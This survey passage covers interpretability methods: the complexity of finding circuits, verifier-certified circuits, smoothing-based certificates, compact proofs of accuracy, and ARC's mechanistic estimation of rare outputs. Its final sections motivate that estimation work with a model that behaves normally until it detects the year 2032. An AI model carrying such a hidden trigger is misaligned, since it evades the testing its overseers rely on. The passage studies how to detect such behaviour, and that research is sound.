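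Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, but their experiment does not support so strong a claim. With the residual switched off, their model predicted text about as badly as the concept-only model, so most of its improvement over that model came from the residual, whose contents the user cannot interpret.

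## Circuits certified by formal verification

A short, accurate explanation may exist but take too long to find. The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and there are more than $10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads. Nobody can test them all, so researchers use shortcuts such as removing one component at a time. Complexity theory helps identify searches for which no shortcut is likely to work every time. For small networks, researchers can use verification software to prove that a circuit is faithful over a whole region of inputs.

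### Which searches are hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies questions about circuits in multi-layer perceptrons by computational complexity, treating single neurons as the components. Its main example is the sufficient circuit, which produces the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed.

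| What to find | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons that produce a target output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons, at least one of which is in every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
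| A sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | Polynomial time | Open |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but its solutions are easy to check. For example, one can check that a circuit is sufficient for one input by running it. NP-complete problems can be translated into logical satisfiability problems, for which good practical solvers exist. Checking that a circuit is sufficient for every input is harder, because a network with 100 binary input features has $2^{100}$ possible inputs.

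These searches remain intractable even in shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

The tractable case in the last row uses binary search. We remove neurons in a fixed order, assuming the circuit works with none removed and fails with all removed. We test it with half of them removed, then remove more if it still works and fewer if it doesn't. After about ten tests on a network of 1,000 neurons, we find a working circuit that fails if we remove the next neuron. That neuron is a breaking point, but many of the others in the circuit may be superfluous.

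Adolfi and colleagues argue that this is roughly what ACDC can achieve. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in general, which may be why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. The theorems describe the worst case, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't.

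### When averaging makes the search easier

For explanations in terms of input features, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that global explanations can be easier to compute than local ones. They study sufficient reasons, which are sets of features $S$ that mostly determine the prediction. For a single input $x$, the set must satisfy

$$\Pr_{z}\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big] \ge \delta,$$

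where $z$ is a random input that shares the features in $S$ with $x$. The global version averages this probability over all $x$.

Suppose $f$ outputs 1 if two fair coin flips are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 0) gives 0, and a random input gives the same output with probability 3/4. If we fix the first flip at 1, that probability drops to 1/2. Adding a feature can thus make a local explanation worse, which makes step-by-step search hard. The global average of this probability over all inputs never falls when a feature is added, because knowing more about an input cannot, on average, make its output harder to predict. Here it rises from 0.625 with no flips fixed to 0.75 with one and 1 with both.

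One can therefore start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as the average stays above $\delta$. No proper subset of the resulting set would be enough. If the average is over a fixed dataset, this procedure takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The local version is NP-hard even for decision trees.

Bassan and colleagues also guarantee global explanations within a constant factor of the smallest possible size. The guarantee for sufficient reasons also relies on supermodularity, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. In the example, a flip adds 0.125 on its own and 0.25 after the other flip. This property requires the features to be statistically independent, which rules out pairs such as income and debt.

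These results are compatible with those on circuits, where "global" means agreement on every possible input rather than on average. A criterion averaged over a dataset can also be too easy to satisfy. If every person in the data has a different income, fixing the income leaves only one person, so income alone counts as a perfect explanation.

### Questions for a verifier

Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to agree with the full network on every input in a small region, which sampling cannot establish. For example, a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and a circuit that keeps only the first term agree exactly at $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.7$, but differ by 0.1 at $x = -1$.

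A circuit is input-robust if it is faithful, within a tolerance $\delta$, on every input within a radius $\epsilon$ of given examples. For images, each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$. The removed components usually output zero.

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It tries to prove that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output. A verifier takes only one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the circuit into one, with a shared input and both outputs side by side. An output is forbidden if its two halves differ by more than $\delta$.

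The verifier, α,β-CROWN, carries bounds through the layers. In the example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 0 and 0.1. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it finds an answer or runs out of time.

A circuit is patching-robust if, for every input $z$ in the region, its output on a fixed input $x$ stays within $\delta$ of the network's when the removed components take the values they would have on $z$. The joined network now has two inputs. The full network runs on $z$, and its activations replace those of the removed components in the circuit, which runs on $x$. A version with three branches tests both kinds of robustness together.

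Patching robustness is a weak requirement when the region is small. As the radius shrinks to zero, the removed components keep their normal values, and even a circuit with no components passes. An empty circuit did pass once in the experiments that tested both kinds of robustness together. A patching certificate therefore shows that the output does not depend on how the removed components respond to small input changes, but not that the network can do without their normal activity. Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit was stricter in this respect, because it replaced activations with averages over sentences with other names.

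### Four notions of minimality

Hadad and colleagues illustrate minimality with a network of six components whose outputs are combined by XOR (written $\oplus$):

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

Equal terms cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for all four inputs.

| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
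|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing a certain component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is not subset-minimal, because one can remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and neither part works alone, but it is twice as large as $\{v_1\}$. Hadad and colleagues present the first example as only quasi-minimal. By their definition it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five components changes the output. The full set of six is a better example, since removing $v_6$ has no effect.

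Stronger notions of minimality take more queries to the verifier. For a network with 72 components, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 queries. A single pass that tries to remove each component once takes 72 queries. Repeating the pass until nothing more can be removed guarantees local minimality and takes up to 2,628 queries.

None of these methods guarantees a subset-minimal circuit. In the XOR network, removing components one at a time, in any order, eliminates only $v_6$, because none of the remaining five can be removed individually.

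### Monotonicity and duality

The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. For example, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if this never happens. With a monotonic test, a single pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit, because a component needed in a larger circuit is also needed in any smaller circuit within it.

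Hadad and colleagues prove that a test requiring both kinds of robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, which is easy to arrange. The activations must also be closed under concatenation, meaning that if some components take their values from one input in the region and others from another, a single input in the region must produce the whole combination.

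The second condition almost never holds exactly in a network with several layers. The first layer's activations determine those of the second, so the first layer from one input can be combined with the second layer from another only if the second layer's activations are the same for both. The guarantee of subset-minimality therefore does not strictly apply to the trained networks in the experiments. Letting each removed component vary independently over a wide enough interval would restore monotonicity, but this stricter test would probably produce larger circuits.

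For monotonic tests, one can also find the smallest circuit by using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Suppose a network needs component $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$. Then $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ are blocking sets, and every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each. The smallest sets that do so are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$, which are also the smallest faithful circuits. This duality between blocking sets and faithful circuits holds for any monotonic test. Listing only the small blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, which is the size of the smallest set containing a component from each listed blocking set. If that set is faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists.

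### Results on vision models

Hadad and colleagues tested four small image networks, including TaxiNet, which helps steer aircraft on the ground. For each network, they compared circuits checked only on sampled images with circuits certified at every step of the search. Each circuit was for three images, which came from the same class if the network was a classifier. The circuits' components were neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters in the other networks.

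| Network | Components | Radius $\epsilon$ | Sampled circuits: size | Sampled circuits: robust | Certified circuits: size | Certified circuits: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

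Sampled circuits took under a third of a second to find on average, but most were not robust. The certified circuits were all robust and not much larger. On MNIST, they contained an average of about four neurons that were not in the sampled circuits, and left out fewer than one that was.

Certified circuits get larger as the region grows. At a radius of 0.05, none of the sampled MNIST circuits was robust, and the certified ones needed 29 of the 34 neurons, so they barely simplified the network. For TaxiNet, a radius of 0.01 already required almost all eight filters.

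The percentages also depend on the measure of agreement. For the classifiers, the main test compares only the raw score for the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for objects and digits and 5 for traffic signs. A circuit can pass this test and still predict another class, because the test doesn't limit the other scores. When the test instead required the correct class to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits passed, with only five neurons on average, compared with twelve for the certified circuits.

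Results for patching robustness were similar. Hadad and colleagues had found some circuits by replacing the removed components with zeros or average values, and between 33% and 63% of these were robust. Certified circuits took between 3 and 90 minutes to find. On MNIST, they were smaller than the others (17 neurons compared with 19 or 20), but on CIFAR-10 they kept 66 of the 72 filters. Hadad and colleagues also had to leave out 31% of the CIFAR-10 comparisons because the verifier ran out of time.

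The minimality tests used single MNIST images and blocking sets of up to three neurons, and took thousands of queries per image. Some circuits from the single pass matched the lower bound on circuit size. Binary search was the fastest method but produced larger circuits.

### Stability under changes to the dataset

A circuit also depends on the examples that researchers use to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against small changes to this dataset, using a technique called randomised smoothing. Their method can be added to any algorithm for finding circuits:

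1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$.
2. Run the algorithm on what is left, and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
4. Keep a component if it was selected in clearly more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and reject it if it was left out equally often. Components in between are undecided and also stay out of the circuit.

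To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose somebody changes $r$ of the examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all of the changed examples, and the algorithm then gets exactly the same data as before. The changes can therefore alter the probability that a component is selected by at most $1 - p^r$. If this probability was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 1/2$. The largest such number of changes is

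$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

The experiments on image models used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. After one change, the probability is at least $0.95 - 0.4 = 0.55$, but after two it could be as low as 0.31, so $r = 1$. The changes may be additions, deletions or replacements. The probabilities are estimates, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues prove that components in the certified circuit keep their majority under up to $r$ dataset edits, which is weaker than their description of the circuit as unchanged. A component whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 still has a majority but no longer reaches the threshold, so repeating the procedure on the edited dataset would leave it undecided and drop it from the circuit.

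On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of circuits found by a standard gradient-based method, and they used far fewer connections. For indirect object identification (IOI), they used 13% of all connections instead of 30%. On ResNet-101, an image classifier, the certified method found a separate circuit for each of 100 classes. These circuits labelled 95% of images correctly using 34% of the channels, while the uncertified method's circuits labelled 83% correctly using 70% of the channels.

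The accuracy figure for ResNet-101 does not measure faithfulness, because the full network scored 78%. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile images. On a set of difficult photographs, the circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the circuits and the network disagreed on at least 87% of the images. The circuits do not reproduce the network's behavior on these photographs, though they may well have isolated useful evidence for each class.

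The largest certificates are also hard to interpret. For two of the language tasks, $p$ was 0.99 and the dataset had 100 prompts, which gives radii between 42 and 59. With these settings, runs have one prompt on average, and 37% have none. A component can therefore be selected in 85% of runs only if the algorithm also selects it when given no data, so these radii depend on how the software handles empty datasets. The certificate for ordinary IOI prompts, with $p = 0.95$ and a radius of 9, largely avoids this problem. Stability is valuable only in combination with faithfulness, since an algorithm that always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable.

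### Large language models

Computing time is the main obstacle to verifying circuits in language models. Exact verification is NP-hard, and joining the network to its circuit makes the problem two or three times larger. Current verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult. Hadad and colleagues allowed 45 seconds of search per query. Even if a verifier could complete each query on GPT-2 small within that limit, checking each of the model's 32,491 connections once could take 17 days.

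Choosing the region is also harder for text than for images. A slightly altered image is still an image, but a small change to the vectors that represent a text usually gives vectors that correspond to no text. A more useful guarantee for IOI would cover every sentence that fits a template, but those sentences form a very large set of separate points.

Smoothing avoids both problems because it only requires running the circuit-finding algorithm many times. On ResNet-101, storing intermediate results reduced the computation for 1,000 runs to about 2.4 times that for one run. Anani and colleagues expect the method to work on larger language models but have not tested it on any.

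### What the components mean

Neither kind of certificate explains what a circuit's components do or bounds the accuracy of the network itself. In one certified circuit for a picture of a bird, Hadad and colleagues found a filter that the sampled circuit lacked. The filter responded strongly to the part of the image where the test had altered the pixels most, which suggests that it helps to stabilise the output there. They offer this only as an informal observation, and the proof would still be valid if the filter did something else.

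A certificate for one circuit also does not rule out others. In the XOR example, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ are both faithful on every input, so no stricter test of outputs could distinguish them. But the first copies $x_2$, while the second computes it from $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$.

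## Performance proofs and estimates built from a mechanism

A certified circuit agrees with its network, but the network may be bad at its task. A compact proof gives a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. Running the network on every input also gives such a minimum, so understanding the mechanism is useful here only if it gives a good minimum with much less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on a task small enough to compare it with running the network on every input.

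### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest number in a sequence of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. On average, they got 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each step up in a number's size multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Copying then raises the attended number's output score relative to the other scores in proportion to that attention, by about 21.7 on average. A direct path from the last input number to the output bypasses the head and changes scores by only about 2.5.

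For the input 20, 23, 21, 22, these averages give the number 23 about 71% of the attention and 22 about 21%, so the score for 23 is ahead by roughly $21.7 \times 0.5 \approx 11$, far more than the direct path can reverse. For the input 23, 22, 22, 22, the three 22s together get 47% of the attention, so the lead shrinks to about 1.5 and the direct path could change the answer. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

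Gross and colleagues supported this account with the usual kinds of evidence. For instance, removing the effect of position on attention left accuracy practically unchanged (99.93%).

### From an interpretation to a lower bound

A compact proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a theorem, proved by hand, that this number never exceeds the true accuracy of any network $\mathcal{M}$ with this architecture:

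$$C(\mathcal{M}) \le \text{accuracy}(\mathcal{M}).$$

Running $C$ on one set of weights completes the proof for that network. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations $C$ performs.

The interpretation guides the design of $C$, but the theorem does not depend on the interpretation being correct. If it is wrong for some network, $C$ returns a low but still valid bound. $C$ ensures this by assigning the most harmful possible values to the parts that the interpretation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This is a harsher test than replacing those parts with averages, as was done for the IOI circuit.

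The longest proof is brute force, where $C$ simply runs the network on every input. A much shorter one, the cubic proof, uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Fix the last number and some wrong answer. Let $a_i > 0$ be the attention to the number at position $i$ before normalisation, $u_i$ the amount by which copying that number favours the wrong answer over the right one, and $d$ the same quantity for the direct path. The wrong answer loses if

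$$\frac{\sum_i a_i u_i}{\sum_i a_i} + d < 0, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_i a_i(u_i + d) < 0.$$

The second form has a separate term for each number, so, leaving aside the small effects of position, the sum for the input 5, 40, 12, 9 is the average of the sums for 5, 40, 5, 9 and 12, 40, 12, 9. If the network gets those two inputs right, it must also get 5, 40, 12, 9 right. $C$ therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming the least favourable order. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

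Even shorter proofs avoid looping over triples of numbers by taking the worst value of each part of the network separately. This can combine values that never occur together. Suppose a score is $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$. When $y=1$, the smallest value of $f$ is 10 and $g$ is either 0 or 1. When $y=2$, the smallest value of $f$ is 2 and $g$ is either 8 or 9. The true minimum is 10, but adding the separate minima of $f$ and $g$, which are 2 and 0, gives only 2.

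Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of $g$ over $z$ (0.5 or 8.5) into the first term. The first term is then at least 10.5 and the remainder of $g$ is at least −0.5, so the bound is again 10. Averaging helps when $g$ varies little with $z$, and the interpretation indicates which parts of the network behave this way.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
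|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ | 67.5% |
| The same with a cruder error bound | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ | 28.4% |

The unexplained dimensions are the free parameters one would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the structure used in the proof. For brute force, these are the output scores for all 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

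The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the operations by another factor of 16 loses 25 points. From brute force to cubic to sub-cubic, shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, but the shortest proofs don't show this pattern. Simplifying the attention leaves fewer dimensions unexplained but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The bottleneck seems to be the copying part, for which Gross and colleagues found no low-compute bound that avoids multiplying out its matrices.

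### Tight bounds and faithful interpretations

The simplified attention in the table starts from a 64-by-64 matrix of attention scores, one for each pair of last number and attended number. Under the interpretation, the score depends only on the size of the attended number, which would make this matrix a single simple component. In the trained networks, the largest component is on average about 620 times as large as the next. Several of the sub-cubic proofs keep only this component and assume the worst case for the rest.

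A given program takes about as many operations on one trained network as on another, so proof length does not explain the differences between their bounds. Networks whose attention matrix was closer to a single component had higher guaranteed accuracy. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in the bound. A less faithful interpretation leaves a larger remainder, so the bound must allow for more harm from it.

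A tight bound from a short proof is good evidence that the interpretation is faithful. A loose bound is weaker evidence against it, because the looseness may come from the mathematics used to derive the bound. For example, the averaging step doubled the guaranteed accuracy on the same networks with the same number of unexplained dimensions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers found it, and they list two later papers on the method. Gross and colleagues also tried it on 604 networks trained with other sequence lengths. None of their networks had MLPs or normalisation layers, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into them.

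### How small errors make a bound worthless

The attention matrix is a product of several smaller matrices. Simplifying each one separately would save more computation, and each simplification causes only a small error. But the bound that $C$ computes must then cover the case where the errors combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues found that this bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial.

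For example, suppose a layer has 100 numbers, each with an error of 0.1 in an unknown direction, and each number in the next layer is a weighted sum of these, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs of the errors and weights are unrelated, most of the errors cancel, and the typical error in the next layer is again about 0.1. If all the errors push the sum in the same direction, its error is 1. After three such layers, the typical error is still about 0.1, but the worst case is 100.

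A proof could avoid this by explaining why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks, no such explanation is both short and understandable to people. They suggest relaxing the requirement from worst-case guarantees to heuristic estimates of the typical case.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, is working on ways to estimate a network's average output from its weights, and especially the probability that the network does something catastrophic. Running the network on random inputs is a poor way to measure rare behaviour. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

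Knowing the structure behind a rare event can make its probability much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it would take about $10^{18}$ random runs, but estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes only about 3 million. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (Neyman et al., 2025) gives this example and sets out the conjecture behind the programme.

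ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the structure of the network. A mechanistic method may run the network on some inputs, but it must not assume that other inputs behave similarly. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with $2^n$ possible inputs suggests an average output of 0, and 100 test runs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$ unless the method also had a structural reason to expect 1 elsewhere. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture is not fully formal.

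The conjecture is called the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context that specifies which question to answer. For every architecture, there should be an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ about as long as $\theta$ or shorter, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

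The right-hand side is the error of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and $G$ may take only about as long as those runs would. If there were only one question, $\pi$ could contain the answer. The huge number of contexts prevents this trivial solution because $\pi$ is too short to list an answer for each.

The argument for the principle is that a large deviation from a naive estimate must have a cause. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a logical circuit with 100 input bits will output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. If the cause is that parts of the circuit are correlated because they share inputs, $\pi$ can describe the correlation. If only ten of the bits affect the output and the 49% is an accident, $\pi$ can identify those bits, and $G$ can check all 1,024 combinations. This makes the principle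 plausible but does not show that every deviation has an explanation short enough to use.

Neyman and colleagues claim only to match sampling in the general case, but they hope to do much better on highly structured networks. They also conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, including those that do not use sampling, if the method is given information about how the parameters were selected. If they are right, one could estimate, without running any games, how often one chess-playing network would beat another. The evidence so far consists of special cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating what fraction of space satisfies a set of random linear inequalities.

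Success would not necessarily make networks understandable to people. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because only the estimator has to use it.

### A mean and a variance through one ReLU unit

ARC's main method is cumulant propagation, which passes a statistical summary of the activations through the network layer by layer. The simplest summary consists of means and variances. Suppose the input $z$ to a ReLU unit has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density, then

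$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2] = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma).$$

For $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the output has mean 0.399 and mean square 0.5, so its variance is $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$. Both numbers are exact and require no sampling.

The approximation begins at the next layer. Suppose a second unit receives the sum of two independent outputs of this kind, which has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682. If we treat the sum as normally distributed and apply the first formula again, we estimate that the second unit's output has mean 0.871. But the sum is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the true mean is 0.798. The estimate is too high because a normal distribution with this mean and variance puts 17% of its probability below zero.

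Keeping more detail makes the estimate more accurate. Cumulants are a series of statistics that starts with means (first order) and covariances (second order). Third-order cumulants measure skewness, and for a normal distribution all cumulants from the third order up are zero. Correcting for the skewness of the sum lowers the estimate from 0.871 to 0.833, which removes about half the error.

Width also helps, because a unit in a wide random network adds up hundreds of outputs with random weights, which makes its input much closer to normal than a sum of two. Units in the same layer are correlated, so the full method must also track cumulants that involve several units at once. A layer with 256 units has about 16.8 million third-order cumulants, so efficient storage matters.

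### The result for wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove that cumulant propagation beats sampling in one setting. The network is an MLP with $n$ units per layer. Its weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution, as at the start of training, and its inputs are also normally distributed. For a target error $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while their best method takes time proportional to

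$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is faster by a factor of the width. The theorem assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, that the depth stays fixed as the width grows, and that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$. The error is an average over random choices of the weights.

Their experiments used ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover. At width 256 and with the same number of operations, the methods had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, sampling was better than the most detailed version, which uses fourth-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the methods often take longer to run than sampling, because the code is not optimised for the hardware.

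The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that a unit outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, which makes the average output a small probability. Their method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. That many random runs would almost always give an estimate of zero.

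The methods' main weakness on random networks is depth. In 2026, ARC and the company AIcrowd held a contest to improve the methods, which ARC said in its announcement break down as networks get deeper. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. A deep random network neither damps nor amplifies an error in the estimated mean, so the errors from all the layers accumulate.

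For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo measured an advantage of about 200 times over sampling on these networks, using a third-order method with a simplified fourth-order correction. The correction uses constants that 504aldo fitted to eight example networks, so the estimates do not come purely from the weights. Still, the results of the two phases fit the theory well, since the method improves with width and deteriorates with depth.

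### Trained networks

These results do not automatically apply to trained networks. Cumulant propagation leaves out high-order cumulants because they are small in wide random networks, but training can make some of them important. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

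A better test is to estimate the accuracy of a network that has already learned a task. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks for this purpose. The most studied are recurrent networks whose task is to output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Parameters | Sequence length | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
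| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not competitive |

For the smallest network, the estimate is almost a proof. The difference between its two output scores is linear within each of six regions of the input plane. In four regions, comparing two coefficients shows that every answer is right. In the other two regions, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so mistakes occur only in a wedge that covers about 1/13,000 of the plane.

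The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so this approach fails for the largest network. ARC found that five of that network's 16 hidden units track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest when one position is left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they could not explain most of the other 11 units or control the errors in their approximations, so they had no good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. This partial understanding would count as success in much of the circuit literature.

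ARC also has a stricter standard, surprise accounting, which resembles two-part description length. It sums the bits of surprise in everything checked in the explanation and the surprise that remains in the network's accuracy. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. For the 10-parameter network the total was about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible figure for the optimisation needed. For the 432-parameter network, ARC thinks even the easier goal of matching sampling would be a major breakthrough.

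In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher explains why analysing a network's weights after training may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite a program so that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide its algorithm in the same way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The researcher adds that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

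### What a user may believe

A network with the average cubic bound provably gets at least 95.3% of the 16.8 million inputs right. A valid proof establishes this for those particular weights even if the account of attention and copying is wrong. The proof does not identify which inputs fail. It allows for up to about 790,000 failures, which could all involve the same kind of input, although the average network has only about 13,000. The 95.3% figure applies when every input is equally likely, and another distribution would require another calculation.

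Wu and colleagues' theorem gives no such assurance about one network. It bounds the average squared error over random weights, so at most 1% of random networks can have an error more than ten times the root-mean-square error. Even this limit does not apply to a trained network, because its weights are not a random draw. Neyman and colleagues also do not require the estimator $G$ to verify the explanation $\pi$, so a false explanation could push the estimate up or down, whereas a false interpretation can only lower the bound from a compact proof.

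Ordinary sampling lies between the two. If a network makes no mistakes in a million random runs, one can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million, whatever its internal structure. For rare failures, this is far more informative than the cubic proof, which allows a failure rate as high as 4.7%. Lowering the sampling bound much further would require more runs.

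A mechanistic estimate can reach lower probabilities, but its user relies on the heuristic assumptions behind it. For common events, users can check those assumptions against samples, as Wu and colleagues did with about 17 billion runs per network. This check is impractical for the very rare events that motivate the method. A network that had learned to misbehave only in 2032 would also contain structure that a random network lacks, and ARC's current estimators cannot account for such structure.
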